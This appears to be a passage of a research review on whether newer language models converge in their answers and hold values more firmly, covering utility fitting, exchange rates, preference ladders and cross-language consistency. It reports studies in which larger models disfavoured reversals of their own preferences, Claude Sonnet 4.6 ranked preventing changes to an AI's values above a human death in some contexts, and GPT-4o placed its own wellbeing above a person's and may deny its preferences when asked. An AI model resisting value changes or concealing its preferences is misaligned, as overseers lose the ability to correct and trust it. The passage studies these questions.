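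Settings complicate comparisons between generations. In 47 of the 105 cases, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, requesting a temperature of 0 did not clearly change how varied the answers were. Reasoning also affects surprisal, which averaged 1.54 bits with default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning across 25 models that let users turn it off. A lineage could therefore seem to grow more conventional just because its developer turned reasoning on by default.

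When models depart from the most common answer, they also often choose the same alternative. When they don't name ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers are mustard. In an earlier round, 44 models asked for an "unusual fruit" answered durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. There are also signs that models from the same developer resemble each other, since they share particular rare answers more often than their overall rate of unusual answers would predict.

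### Where the common answer comes from

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so we can see when the common answers appear. Parikh tested three such series, and in each the largest shift toward the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, measured 5.88 bits before post-training and 2.44 after fine-tuning. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning lowered the figure only slightly, to 2.18 and then 2.15. In another series, Tülu 3, those later stages moved the model slightly away from the common answers.

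Part of the first step is just learning to answer questions, because a model without post-training often continues the text in some other way. Parikh therefore looked directly at the probabilities these models gave to a short list of popular answers. The models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. So in most categories, fine-tuning seems to have made the model consistently give the answer it already ranked first.

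"Serendipity" was an exception. OLMo 3.1 32B never picked it before post-training, picked it 14% of the time after fine-tuning, and then picked it less often after each later stage. The fine-tuning data included a synthetic tool for producing random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often. This may be a small example of one model's habit passing to another through training data, but Parikh has not shown that the tool caused the increase.

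DeepSeek's models show that post-training can also widen a model's answers, so narrowing in one release need not persist in the next. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2, which DeepSeek developed from V3-0324 rather than from scratch, did so in only 7.

Later training stages may matter more for longer answers. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers during some kinds of post-training, track human ratings less well when people consider the answers about equally good. Training on such scores could arbitrarily favour one good answer over another, and models trained on similar scores could come to favour the same one.

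### Falling distance or rising distance?

Two studies of longer answers reach opposite conclusions about whether models are converging. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models suggested unusual uses for ten everyday objects and answered 100 of the requests that Jiang and colleagues had collected. The study compared models from different developers that came out at around the same time. The embedding distance (1 minus similarity) between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the other requests. It fell in all 1,000 random selections of models from each developer.

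*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open-weight models, using one release per family per year from 2024 to 2026. The study collected at least 30 usable answers from each model to each of 279 requests and compared them on 25 metrics covering content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Distances between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 metrics and fell on 17 of those. Distances between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 metrics and rose on 14 of those.

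The choice of metric alone can produce this disagreement. In Qiu and colleagues' data, embedding distance between models also fell, but other metrics moved differently.

| What the metric compares | Change in between-model distance, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | −10.0% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared sequences of words (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Whether the answer contains a list | −39.8% |
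| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Whether the answer ends with a stock phrase | +169.0% |

The first two rows both measure similarity in meaning, using the same embedding model. The first represents each whole answer as one vector, which mainly reflects its topic. The second matches each sentence to the closest one in the other answer and averages the similarity scores. Two answers about what free electricity would change could have similar whole-answer vectors because both discuss industry and the environment, even if they make different claims about them. In a test with 90 pairs of answers, people's ratings of similarity in meaning correlated 0.61 with the sentence-level metric and 0.42 with whole-answer embeddings. That favours the sentence-level result, though the sample is small.

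Counting 14 rises out of 21 also weights every metric equally, so a habit of ending with "I hope this helps" counts as much as the content of the answer. The largest rises are in vocabulary and stock phrases, while the metrics closest to content changed by 10% or less in either direction. This looks more like models developing distinct writing styles than diverging in the views they express.

Patel and colleagues also collected only one answer per model to each request, so they could not measure within-model distance. The formula from the virtue example also holds for embedding distance. Among 18 recent models in Qiu and colleagues' study, the average embedding distance was 0.101 within models and 0.176 between them, so more than half of the between-model distance would remain if all 18 models had the same typical answers. The fall that Patel and colleagues found could come partly or wholly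 from each model repeating itself more.

The samples also differ, since Patel and colleagues included the leading closed models and Qiu and colleagues' generational comparison used mostly small open ones. Growing repetition is still the better-supported result because it appears in most of Qiu and colleagues' metrics. Whether models are also converging depends on which features of their text are compared.

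### From trees to values

In the census, "Name a virtue" was among the prompts with the least agreement, and the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23% of answers. Answers to prompts like this also converged less between generations. In categories with a very dominant answer, average surprisal fell from 1.04 bits in each lineage's oldest model to 0.48 in its newest, but in categories without one it fell only from 2.90 to 2.51. If moral questions resemble the second group, the convergence on answers like "oak" and "hammer" overstates how far models' values have converged.

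Values may not follow the same pattern as words. Naming a virtue is a vocabulary task, and Parikh notes that the census does not cover tone or behaviour in longer conversations. The worldview questionnaire comes closer to measuring values. Models differed more from each other on it than each did between runs, but it covers only one generation. Researchers could calculate the same two distances for each new release, using repeated verdicts on moral dilemmas.

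Even then, a model can give a stable answer without holding it strongly. It gives up nothing by saying "elm" instead of "oak". A model that names honesty every time may only be confidently bland, since it could still choose a kind lie whenever the truth has a downside.

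## Do newer models hold their preferences more firmly when values conflict?

Researchers use *forced choice* to test whether a model keeps to a value when doing so means giving up something else. The model is given two options and has to name one. Its answers to many such pairs show which options it tends to pick and how reliably.

### From choices to utilities

The Thurstonian model is a statistical model that turns these choices into a scale. It gives each option a utility, a number for how much the AI favours it, and lets that number vary from one occasion to the next. The utilities of option A form a bell curve with average μA and variance σA². On each occasion, the AI behaves as if it drew one utility for each option and picked the higher one. The probability that it picks A over B is

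P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If both variances are 1, the square root is about 1.41. A utility gap of 0.5 then gives Φ(0.35), or 64%, and a gap of 1.5 gives Φ(1.06), or 86%.

The Bradley–Terry model is closely related. It treats the difference between two options' scores as the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Researchers often convert these scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning and a 400-point lead means 91%. In both models, choice probabilities depend only on the gap between utilities relative to the noise, so sharpening appears as wider gaps.

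Decisiveness is a preference's distance from fifty-fifty, so a 64% preference scores 14 percentage points and an 86% preference scores 36. Incoherence shows up as cycles, such as choosing truth over kindness, kindness over loyalty, and loyalty over truth. The *cycle probability* is the share of all sets of three values that form a cycle. It would be 25% for a model that chose at random between each pair, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

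Cycles become rarer when preferences sharpen, even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a model compares each pair of three options once, and the options have average utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, each with a variance of 1. It will produce a cycle about 20% of the time. If the average utilities are 0, 1.5 and 3 with the same variances, the rate falls to about 3%. A study that finds both stronger preferences and fewer cycles may therefore have measured the same change twice.

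### Firm rankings and mild exchange rates

Decisiveness doesn't show how much a model would give up for its favourite option. An *exchange rate* does, because it is the number of units of one good that the model treats as equal to one unit of another. To calculate it, researchers vary the quantities and fit a curve to the utility of *N* units:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *a* is how steeply utility rises with the number of units, and *b* is the utility of a single unit.

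Imagine two models that decide whether a dog shelter or a cat shelter gets a grant. Both choose to save 100 dogs over 100 cats 86% of the time, a utility gap of 1.5. In the first model, *a* is 10 for both animals, so it values 116 cats as much as 100 dogs. In the second, *a* is 0.65, and it takes about 1,000 cats to match 100 dogs. Their rankings are equally firm, but the first model's preference for dogs matters mainly when the numbers of dogs and cats are close.

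The systematization reading predicts values that little can outweigh, so exchange rates test it more directly than decisiveness does. But the second model's high exchange rate could also mean that its choices depend little on numbers, as a confidently bland model's would. Studies should therefore report *a* as well as the exchange rate.

### Coherence and scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that larger models have more coherent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000, or physicists discovering a new particle. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, 20 times per pair, with each option listed first half the time. There are about 125,000 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones, about 9,000 by default. They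 fitted a Thurstonian model to most of the choices and checked how well it predicted the rest.

GPT-4o picked its preferred option 90.3% of the time on average, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its held-out preferences. Mazeika and colleagues ran the same analysis on random answers and got 58.7% and 50.3%. The first figure is above 50% because, in 20 tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side averages about 59%. Fewer tosses would raise that average, so a study that asked old models fewer times than new ones could miss a real rise in decisiveness.

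Larger models were more decisive, and their cycle probability fell below 1%. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. These results are evidence against shrinkage as models grow, but weaker evidence for systematization, because the paper's main tests did not count the values behind the rankings.

Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Some of this convergence may come from measurement error. Small models choose less consistently, and that alone would make their measured utilities look less alike. For example, if two models' true utilities correlate at 0.9 but only half of the variation in each set of scores is real, the scores will correlate at 0.45. If 95% of the variation is real, the scores will correlate at 0.86, with no change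 in the true utilities.

In another test, the options included futures in which the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models disfavoured reversals of their strong preferences more than smaller models did. This is firmness in a fairly literal sense, but the models were choosing between written descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that present models resist changes to their values.

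### What does ten to one mean?

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's preferences imply an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

Critics, including the researcher Olli Järviniemi, have questioned what these figures mean. The ten-to-one rate comes from short questions about lives in the abstract, followed by two rounds of curve fitting. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person if it were advising a government or running a hospital. The model also had no way to answer that the lives were equally valuable. A person who believed that they were, but had to pick one, might choose based on some slight association. If that association always favored the same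 group, the result would look like a firm preference. And if the model's answers barely depended on the number of lives, the fitted curve would turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate, as in the second shelter model.

The question's wording is another difficulty. The prompt described the options as observations, then read "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" A model could therefore respond to what an option suggests about the rest of the world. For instance, news that doctors saved ten people in a poor country might suggest that its hospitals are improving.

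These objections weaken the claim that GPT-4o ranks people's lives by nationality in its decisions, but they matter less for comparing releases. If researchers gave the same questions to GPT-4o's successors and the rates moved steadily towards or away from one to one, the trend would be informative even if nobody knew exactly what the rates meant.

### When models have to do what they choose

The models in *Utility Engineering* only had to state a preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models from ten developers to carry out the option they chose. In one experiment, the models picked one of two questions and answered it. Most of the 200 questions came from Quora. In another experiment, the models picked one of two tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments, and started on it. The researchers cut off this work after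 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about the cutoff when they chose.

More capable models had firmer preferences. Capability means a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranged from 12 to 57 in this sample. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). On the occupational tasks, they also had stronger preferences (0.55), but the evidence on cycles was less robust.

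The problem was position bias. Because the researchers randomized the order of the options, a model that always picks the first one is choosing at random, so its choices form many cycles. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this on the occupational tasks, where being listed first multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by 257. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation for cycles weakened only to −0.60 on the Quora questions. On the occupational tasks it was −0.25 (*p* = 0.42), which is no real evidence of a trend.

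Wang and colleagues prefer the full sample because they consider a model incoherent if its choices form cycles, whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting a model's behaviour. But a habit of picking the first option isn't a value, so losing it doesn't mean a model holds its values more firmly. Their measure of strength is more useful here because it removes this position bias. Capability accounts for 26% of the variation in strength on one set and 30% on the other.

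The trend in cycles may partly reflect reasoning, a setting that developers now switch on more often. Six of the eight models that scored above 40 on the index could reason before answering, compared with three of the nine that scored below 30. The models that reasoned also had much smaller position biases on average.

Some of the firm preferences were for avoiding controversy. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 Elo points, which means a model picks such a question over an otherwise similar, comfortable one only 14% of the time. A confidently bland model would behave much like this, choosing decisively to stay out of arguments.

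In a third experiment, models could choose a shorter or longer version of the same job, such as sorting 40 words or 80. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones of the same length. This gap grew with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned and 0.58 among the nine that never did, though the second could be chance (*p* = 0.10). Wang and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to train for this preference, since customers often want AI to do their tedious work. A preference can evidently be stronger in more capable models without anyone having chosen it.

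### Seven rungs

A model could show few preference cycles among a fixed set of outcomes because it has memorized a ranking. It might have learned from its training text that cures rank above money and money above mugs, yet have no underlying value that determines where a new outcome ranks. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested for this by making the outcomes better or worse.

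They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-rung ladders. They then compared every rung with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers a new well to a new bus route, and a reliable well to an ordinary one, it should also prefer the reliable well to the bus route. So the share of trials in which the ladder outcome wins should never fall as the rungs improve. *Strict monotonicity* is the percentage of these seven-point curves that never fall.

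A memorized ranking doesn't cover the new rungs, but a real concern for clean water implies where each version of the well should go. The test also needs no outside standard of what the model ought to value. Ajayi and colleagues kept only the 100 of 146 ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, confirmed in three separate checks. When the tested models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, their choices matched the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. So when a curve dips, the model's choices are usually contradicting its own preferences.

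On average, 59.5% of the curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 without post-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. These rates are far above chance, since seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 attempts. Most of the failing curves rose overall but dipped somewhere. Ajayi and colleagues observe that the models were decisive in single comparisons, with win rates near 0% or 100%, but that these choices were inconsistent with one another.

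Larger models did not consistently do better. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized Mini did better than the smaller Nano and the full model. Reasoning made a large difference in this family, but not in all the others.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off → on | Curves with a clear upward trend, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
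| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

The last column gives a reason to be cautious about the improvement from reasoning. A curve that stays at 100% on all seven rungs passes because it never falls, even though the model's choices don't respond to the ladder. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear upward trend, and the average curve for Opus 4.6, the top scorer, was notably flat. Some flat curves are sensible, since a model that cares about endangered species may prefer even the worst rung of a conservation ladder to a coffee mug. But a confidently bland model could also pass this way, so researchers should choose comparison items that beat a ladder's low rungs and lose to its high ones.

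The gains from reasoning were also uneven across subjects. For GPT-5.4, the pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The systematization reading predicts growth in a few values and not in others, but the evidence here is limited to four ladders about life and species and one about religion.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might make small models' values more coherent than those of the large models they learn from. Mini's lead over the full GPT-5.4 fits this idea, but Nano's score counts against it if Nano was also distilled. The paper did not compare any student directly with a known teacher.

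Despite these complications, ladders are well suited to comparing generations. Researchers can write new rungs for every round, so a later model cannot do well just because it was trained on the old ones. A ladder also measures how a model responds to changing stakes, which decisiveness and cycle probability do not. The rung at which a model switches from the comparison outcome to the ladder outcome works like an exchange rate between the two. If each release in a lineage switched at a lower rung, newer models would be giving more weight to the value behind that ladder.

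### The order is stable, the intensity isn't

Economists have their own tests of whether choices reflect stable preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments, such as a portfolio with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation or one with a 12% expected return and a 20% standard deviation. They scored the choices from 0 to 1 on six principles of rational choice.

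Every model always preferred a portfolio that was better in both respects. This is consistent with the ladder results, because the models here compared a better and a worse version directly, which the models Ajayi and colleagues tested also did well. Transitivity, the absence of cycles in a model's preferences, was also high, ranging from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a perfect 1 for several models.

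The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a plainly inferior third portfolio should not change the odds between the first two. Scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not, and that this instability affects choices only when the model is close to indifferent. This is another reason for caution about exchange rates, since researchers calculate them by finding the point of indifference.

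Buchanan and Foster also estimated how sharply choices respond to utility, in a sample that includes two of Google's Gemma models. In Gemma 2 9B, one extra unit of utility (roughly one percentage point of return) raises the log-odds of choosing an option by 0.249, which turns an even choice into a 56% preference. In Gemma 4 31B, it raises the log-odds by 1.482, which turns an even choice into an 81% preference.

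This looks like sharpening within a lineage, but the newer model is more than three times as large. Size alone could plausibly explain much of the difference, because the same measure is four times as high in Llama 3.1 70B as in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from the same generation. The newer Gemma was also worse at ignoring the inferior option. When both portfolios were identical, it chose almost entirely by position, while Gemma 2 treated them much more equally, so sharpening may magnify a model's biases along with its preferences.

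### Capability is not release order

None of these findings directly answers the question about newer models, because a newer model is not always more capable. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after o3, but in Wang and colleagues' sample gpt-oss-120b scores 24 on the capability index and o3 scores 38.

Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with release dates and found similar results. Newer models had stronger preferences on the Quora questions (a correlation of 0.62) and the occupational tasks (0.53), and fewer cycles (−0.69 and −0.41, respectively). This is the most direct evidence so far that newer models choose more firmly, and it counts against simple shrinkage.

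The rise could still reflect differences between developers. Meta contributes only two older Llama models to the sample, both near the bottom of the capability index, while Moonshot and MiniMax contribute one recent model each. If Meta's models had always been less decisive than Moonshot's, the sample would show decisiveness rising over time even if no developer's models had changed.

Anyone could remove this problem by sorting the same data by lineage, because Wang and colleagues have published their models' responses. But the sample contains only three pairs of successive models with the same product tier and reasoning setting: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, and GPT-5.2 and 5.4. If nothing had changed between generations, all three pairs would still show a rise 12.5% of the time by chance. Bringing that probability below 5% would take at least five pairs, all rising.

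Each release would also need its own correction for position bias, because the bias can change abruptly between releases. Between two equally attractive occupational tasks, Sonnet 4.5 would pick the second about 98% of the time, while Sonnet 4.6 would pick the first about 76% of the time. Separating the effect of release order from that of capability is harder, because newer models in a lineage are usually more capable. One solution is to compare a new small model with an old large one that has the same capability score. If the new model still has firmer preferences, greater capability cannot be the reason.

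Studies should report what a model prefers as well as how strongly, because a firm preference can be completely new. The nonprofit CivAI built a demo in which models choose their favourite person from a list of four technology executives and Mahatma Gandhi. In ten test runs described in The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, Grok 4.1 Fast always chose Elon Musk, whose company built it, while the earlier Grok 3 preferred Gandhi. The toy models of shrinkage and sharpening never reverse a preference, so neither describes this pair. A choice by the developer is a more natural explanation, and training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target. When Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A lineage study therefore has to measure both how closely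 each model's ranking matches its predecessor's and how strong each model's preferences are.

*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) may become a public source of repeated measurements. It ranks people, companies and countries by how much current models favour them. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the site, asks each model about every pair in both orders with reasoning off, fits a Bradley–Terry model and publishes the result for each pair. The dashboard currently covers one recent model from each of several developers, plus a second from Anthropic, so it provides a baseline but not yet repeated measurements over time.

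The dashboard also has only one answer for each order of the options, so it can't show how decisive a model is about any single pair. It records a tie both when a model's choice depends on the order and when the model refuses, so a tie could reflect either indifference or reluctance to answer. Future rounds could fix this by repeating each question and counting refusals separately.

The site also has rankings of sports and Pokémon, which could represent taste in Ngo's comparison of taste with morals. If newer models were firmer about which countries they trust but no firmer about which Pokémon they like, a general sharpening of all choices probably wouldn't explain the difference.

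## Does a model show the same values in different contexts?

Under the systematization reading, one value should guide a model's choices in situations that have little in common. If a model's main concern is suffering, that concern should explain its choices when it plans a hospital's night shifts, advises a farmer on transporting pigs and edits a school's rules on phones. Its choices will vary with the facts, but the reason behind them should stay the same.

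Uniform verdicts are weaker evidence, because a bland model produces them too. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of them. It rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, so its votes followed neither political side. They could come from a preference for the status quo or from a habit of answering "no". A principle looks unlikely for Mistral Large, the other frequent No-voter, because it rejected 83% of the proposals in German but at most 52% in Romansh, even if its many refusals count as No.

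### The share of variation that stays the same

Suppose researchers score a model on ten values in several contexts and repeat each test. The scores vary for three reasons. Some values score higher than others in every context, which is the stable value variance. Some score high in one context and low in another, which is the value-by-context variance. Repeated runs of the same test also differ by chance, which is the error variance. Context consistency is the share that is stable:

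context consistency = stable value variance / (stable + value-by-context + error)

The table applies this *variance-components ratio* to an invented early model and two possible successors.

| Model | Stable | Value-by-context | Error | Ratio | Ratio without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After systematization | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75 | 0.83 |
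| After shrinkage | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.06 / 0.65 = 0.09 | 0.40 |

In this example, shrinkage divides the variances for stable values and context by ten but leaves the error variance unchanged. The ratio drops from 0.30 to 0.09 because error now makes up most of the total, even though context matters as much as before relative to the stable values. Averaging over many runs removes the error and raises the ratio to 0.40. Studies should therefore report all three variances.

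A high ratio doesn't rule out confident blandness, since a model that puts neutrality first in every context would also score close to 1.

*PTCBENCH* (2026), a test of personality in language models, uses the conventional thresholds for ratios of this kind, with reliability rated poor below 0.50 and excellent above 0.90. People would often fail that standard. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), only about 27% of the variation in the psychological traits expressed in people's writing came from stable differences between people, and the rest depended on the occasion. That study compares people rather than one person's values, so it is only a rough benchmark, but it suggests that a model with a ratio of 0.30 could still have values.

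### Four axes from 309,815 conversations

The largest study of values in real use is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. Claude labelled each of 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together and found four main axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (producing a polished result). They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

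Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards deference (0.09 standard deviations from the average conversation) and brevity (0.08). Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution (0.24) and depth (0.23). It warned of risks unprompted more often, but it also challenged users' assumptions and criticized their work more frankly. The frank criticism doesn't fit a trend towards blandness, though the warnings alone might.

These shifts are small compared with the differences between conversations. If both models' conversations form bell curves with a spread of about one standard deviation, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one only about 59% of the time. Based on all three models' positions, the choice of model explains about 3% of the variation on this axis. Zero is the average of the three models, and Opus 4.7 is farthest from it because the other two are similar to each other, so its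 0.24 doesn't mean that it holds its values more firmly than Opus 4.6.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. If all 339 values varied independently and equally, any four axes would capture about 1.2%, so the values have some structure. But because 85% of the variation lies outside these axes, a few concerns probably don't account for nearly everything Claude expresses. If these are the four largest axes, the smallest of them captures at most 3.75% of the variation, and no remaining axis captures more than the smallest does. The effective number of dimensions is then at least about 27.

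This is weaker evidence against systematization than it looks, for two reasons. First, a value that Claude expressed in every conversation would not vary, so it would contribute nothing to any axis. Second, a single principle can look like many values. A model that only wanted to reduce suffering might be patient with a grieving user and blunt with one planning a dangerous hike, and these would be labeled as two values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al.), the earlier Anthropic study that supplied the list of values, found this kind of dependence on the situation. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" mostly in relationship advice and "human agency" mostly in discussions of technology ethics. It also often mirrored its users' values, such as expressing "authenticity" when they did.

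Random labelling errors also lower the 15%, because they add variation that no axis can explain. Other errors could raise it. If the labelling model treats "warmth", "encouragement" and "positivity" as near-synonyms, it will tend to mark all three whenever it detects one, which makes the warmth axis look stronger than it is. A Claude model may also miss habits it shares with the model it is labelling, such as adding a routine caveat. In *Values in the Wild*, human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time, but agreement that the listed values are present doesn't show that none are missing.

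Other studies show how much the labeller can matter. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same material, and differences in the material accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in a score. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic scorers on the same free-text answers. One scorer found more than one active value in 0.3% of the answers, and another in 95.7%. A count of a model's values could therefore depend almost entirely on the choice of scorer. Anyone who repeats Anthropic's study on later releases should keep the original labeller and also relabel a sample with a model from another developer.

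### Languages

Claude's values also shift with the language of the conversation, most of all on the axis from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is. The cause is unknown. Training data may be scarcer in some languages, or Claude may be following different conventions of politeness, in which case some of the variation is appropriate.

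*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) allows language effects to be compared across three generations of OpenAI models. The study gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, four times each. The test places a respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). All five models were on the economic left in every language, but switching from English to Spanish or French reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings between models. Some of those pairs were almost tied in English.

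The researchers repeated the test with machine translations of the English questionnaire, and again with reworded versions in all three languages. Combining their results for the two axes gives the distance between a model's positions in two languages.

| Model | French–English: official, machine-translated, reworded | Spanish–English: official, machine-translated, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3, 6.6, 4.6 | 2.2, 2.7, 0.7 |
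| GPT-4o | 2.6, 2.8, 3.2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9, 1.9, 3.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 1.0 |

The gap between French and English answers shrank after GPT-3.5, whichever version of the questionnaire the researchers used. The systematization reading predicts this rise in context consistency. But the further fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 nearly disappears with the reworded questionnaire, and the Spanish results with that version show no steady trend. The large early drop may also have more to do with competence than with values, because GPT-3.5 may have handled the French statements less reliably. Its French answers put it near the centre of the chart and changed more than the other models' answers when the translation changed.

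In Barmettler's test on Swiss referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four national languages on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral Large did so on only 50%. GPT-5.4 may be consistent partly because it remembers the real results, which are the same in every language. Its German votes matched the real outcome on 98% of the proposals.

### Tasks

In most studies of model preferences, researchers ask questions without a surrounding task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes, such as saving 100 elephants or preventing a death in a particular region, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For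 the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for no region when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

Trhlik and colleagues' figures give mixed support to their description of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B as the least. If correct, that description would count against the idea that more capable models have more consistent values. Context moved an outcome by an average of 2.6 places in Claude's ranking and 2.7 in Llama's. More of Claude's shifts were statistically significant (33% against 12%), as would be expected if its answers contained less noise. Claude's exchange rates did vary more,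 by a factor of 3.68 compared with 1.69. As in the worked example, error has to be separated from real dependence on context before two models can be compared.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* goes further than these studies and reports that values have "crystallized" over successive GPT, Qwen and Llama releases. Its evidence is a set of charts in which later models' answers form tighter clusters. The charts reduce ten value scores to two dimensions with a method that does not reliably preserve the spread of the points, and the paper's own figures for spread don't fall steadily. They are 0.099 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5. The paper's evidence that some values are steadier than others is more useful. When prompts included added social or economic pressure, scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily, while those for universalism and benevolence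 hardly changed. Under the systematization reading, the steady values should gain influence with each release, but the paper doesn't break this result down by generation.

### Do value priorities predict behaviour elsewhere?

If a model has a few general values, its choices in one setting should help predict its behaviour in another. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with LitmusValues, a method that ranks 16 values by a model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but reporting the manipulation would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. If the model chooses to report it, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. LitmusValues uses these wins and losses to calculate an Elo rating for each value.

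The rankings were fairly stable across settings such as healthcare and education, but depended more on who was affected. Models gave justice and privacy much higher priority when humans were affected than when other AIs were. Among ten models, the more capable ones had more similar priorities in the two cases, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between capability and similarity. This fits the systematization reading, though the two rankings would also look more alike if the more capable models made less noisy choices.

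Chiu and colleagues then compared the ratings of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models help with misuse such as cybercrime. Models that put privacy, truthfulness or respect higher in the dilemmas tended to be safer on HarmBench (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), while those that put care, learning or sustainability higher tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55). Six of the 16 values had a significant correlation, and about one would be expected by chance.

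The value ratings are therefore somewhat related to behaviour in a very different test. They explain at most about 30% of the variation in the models' safety ranking, and the six results are not independent, because one value can only rise in a ranking if others fall. The comparison is also between models, so a developer that trains heavily for safety could produce both a high rating for privacy and a good HarmBench score without either depending on the other.

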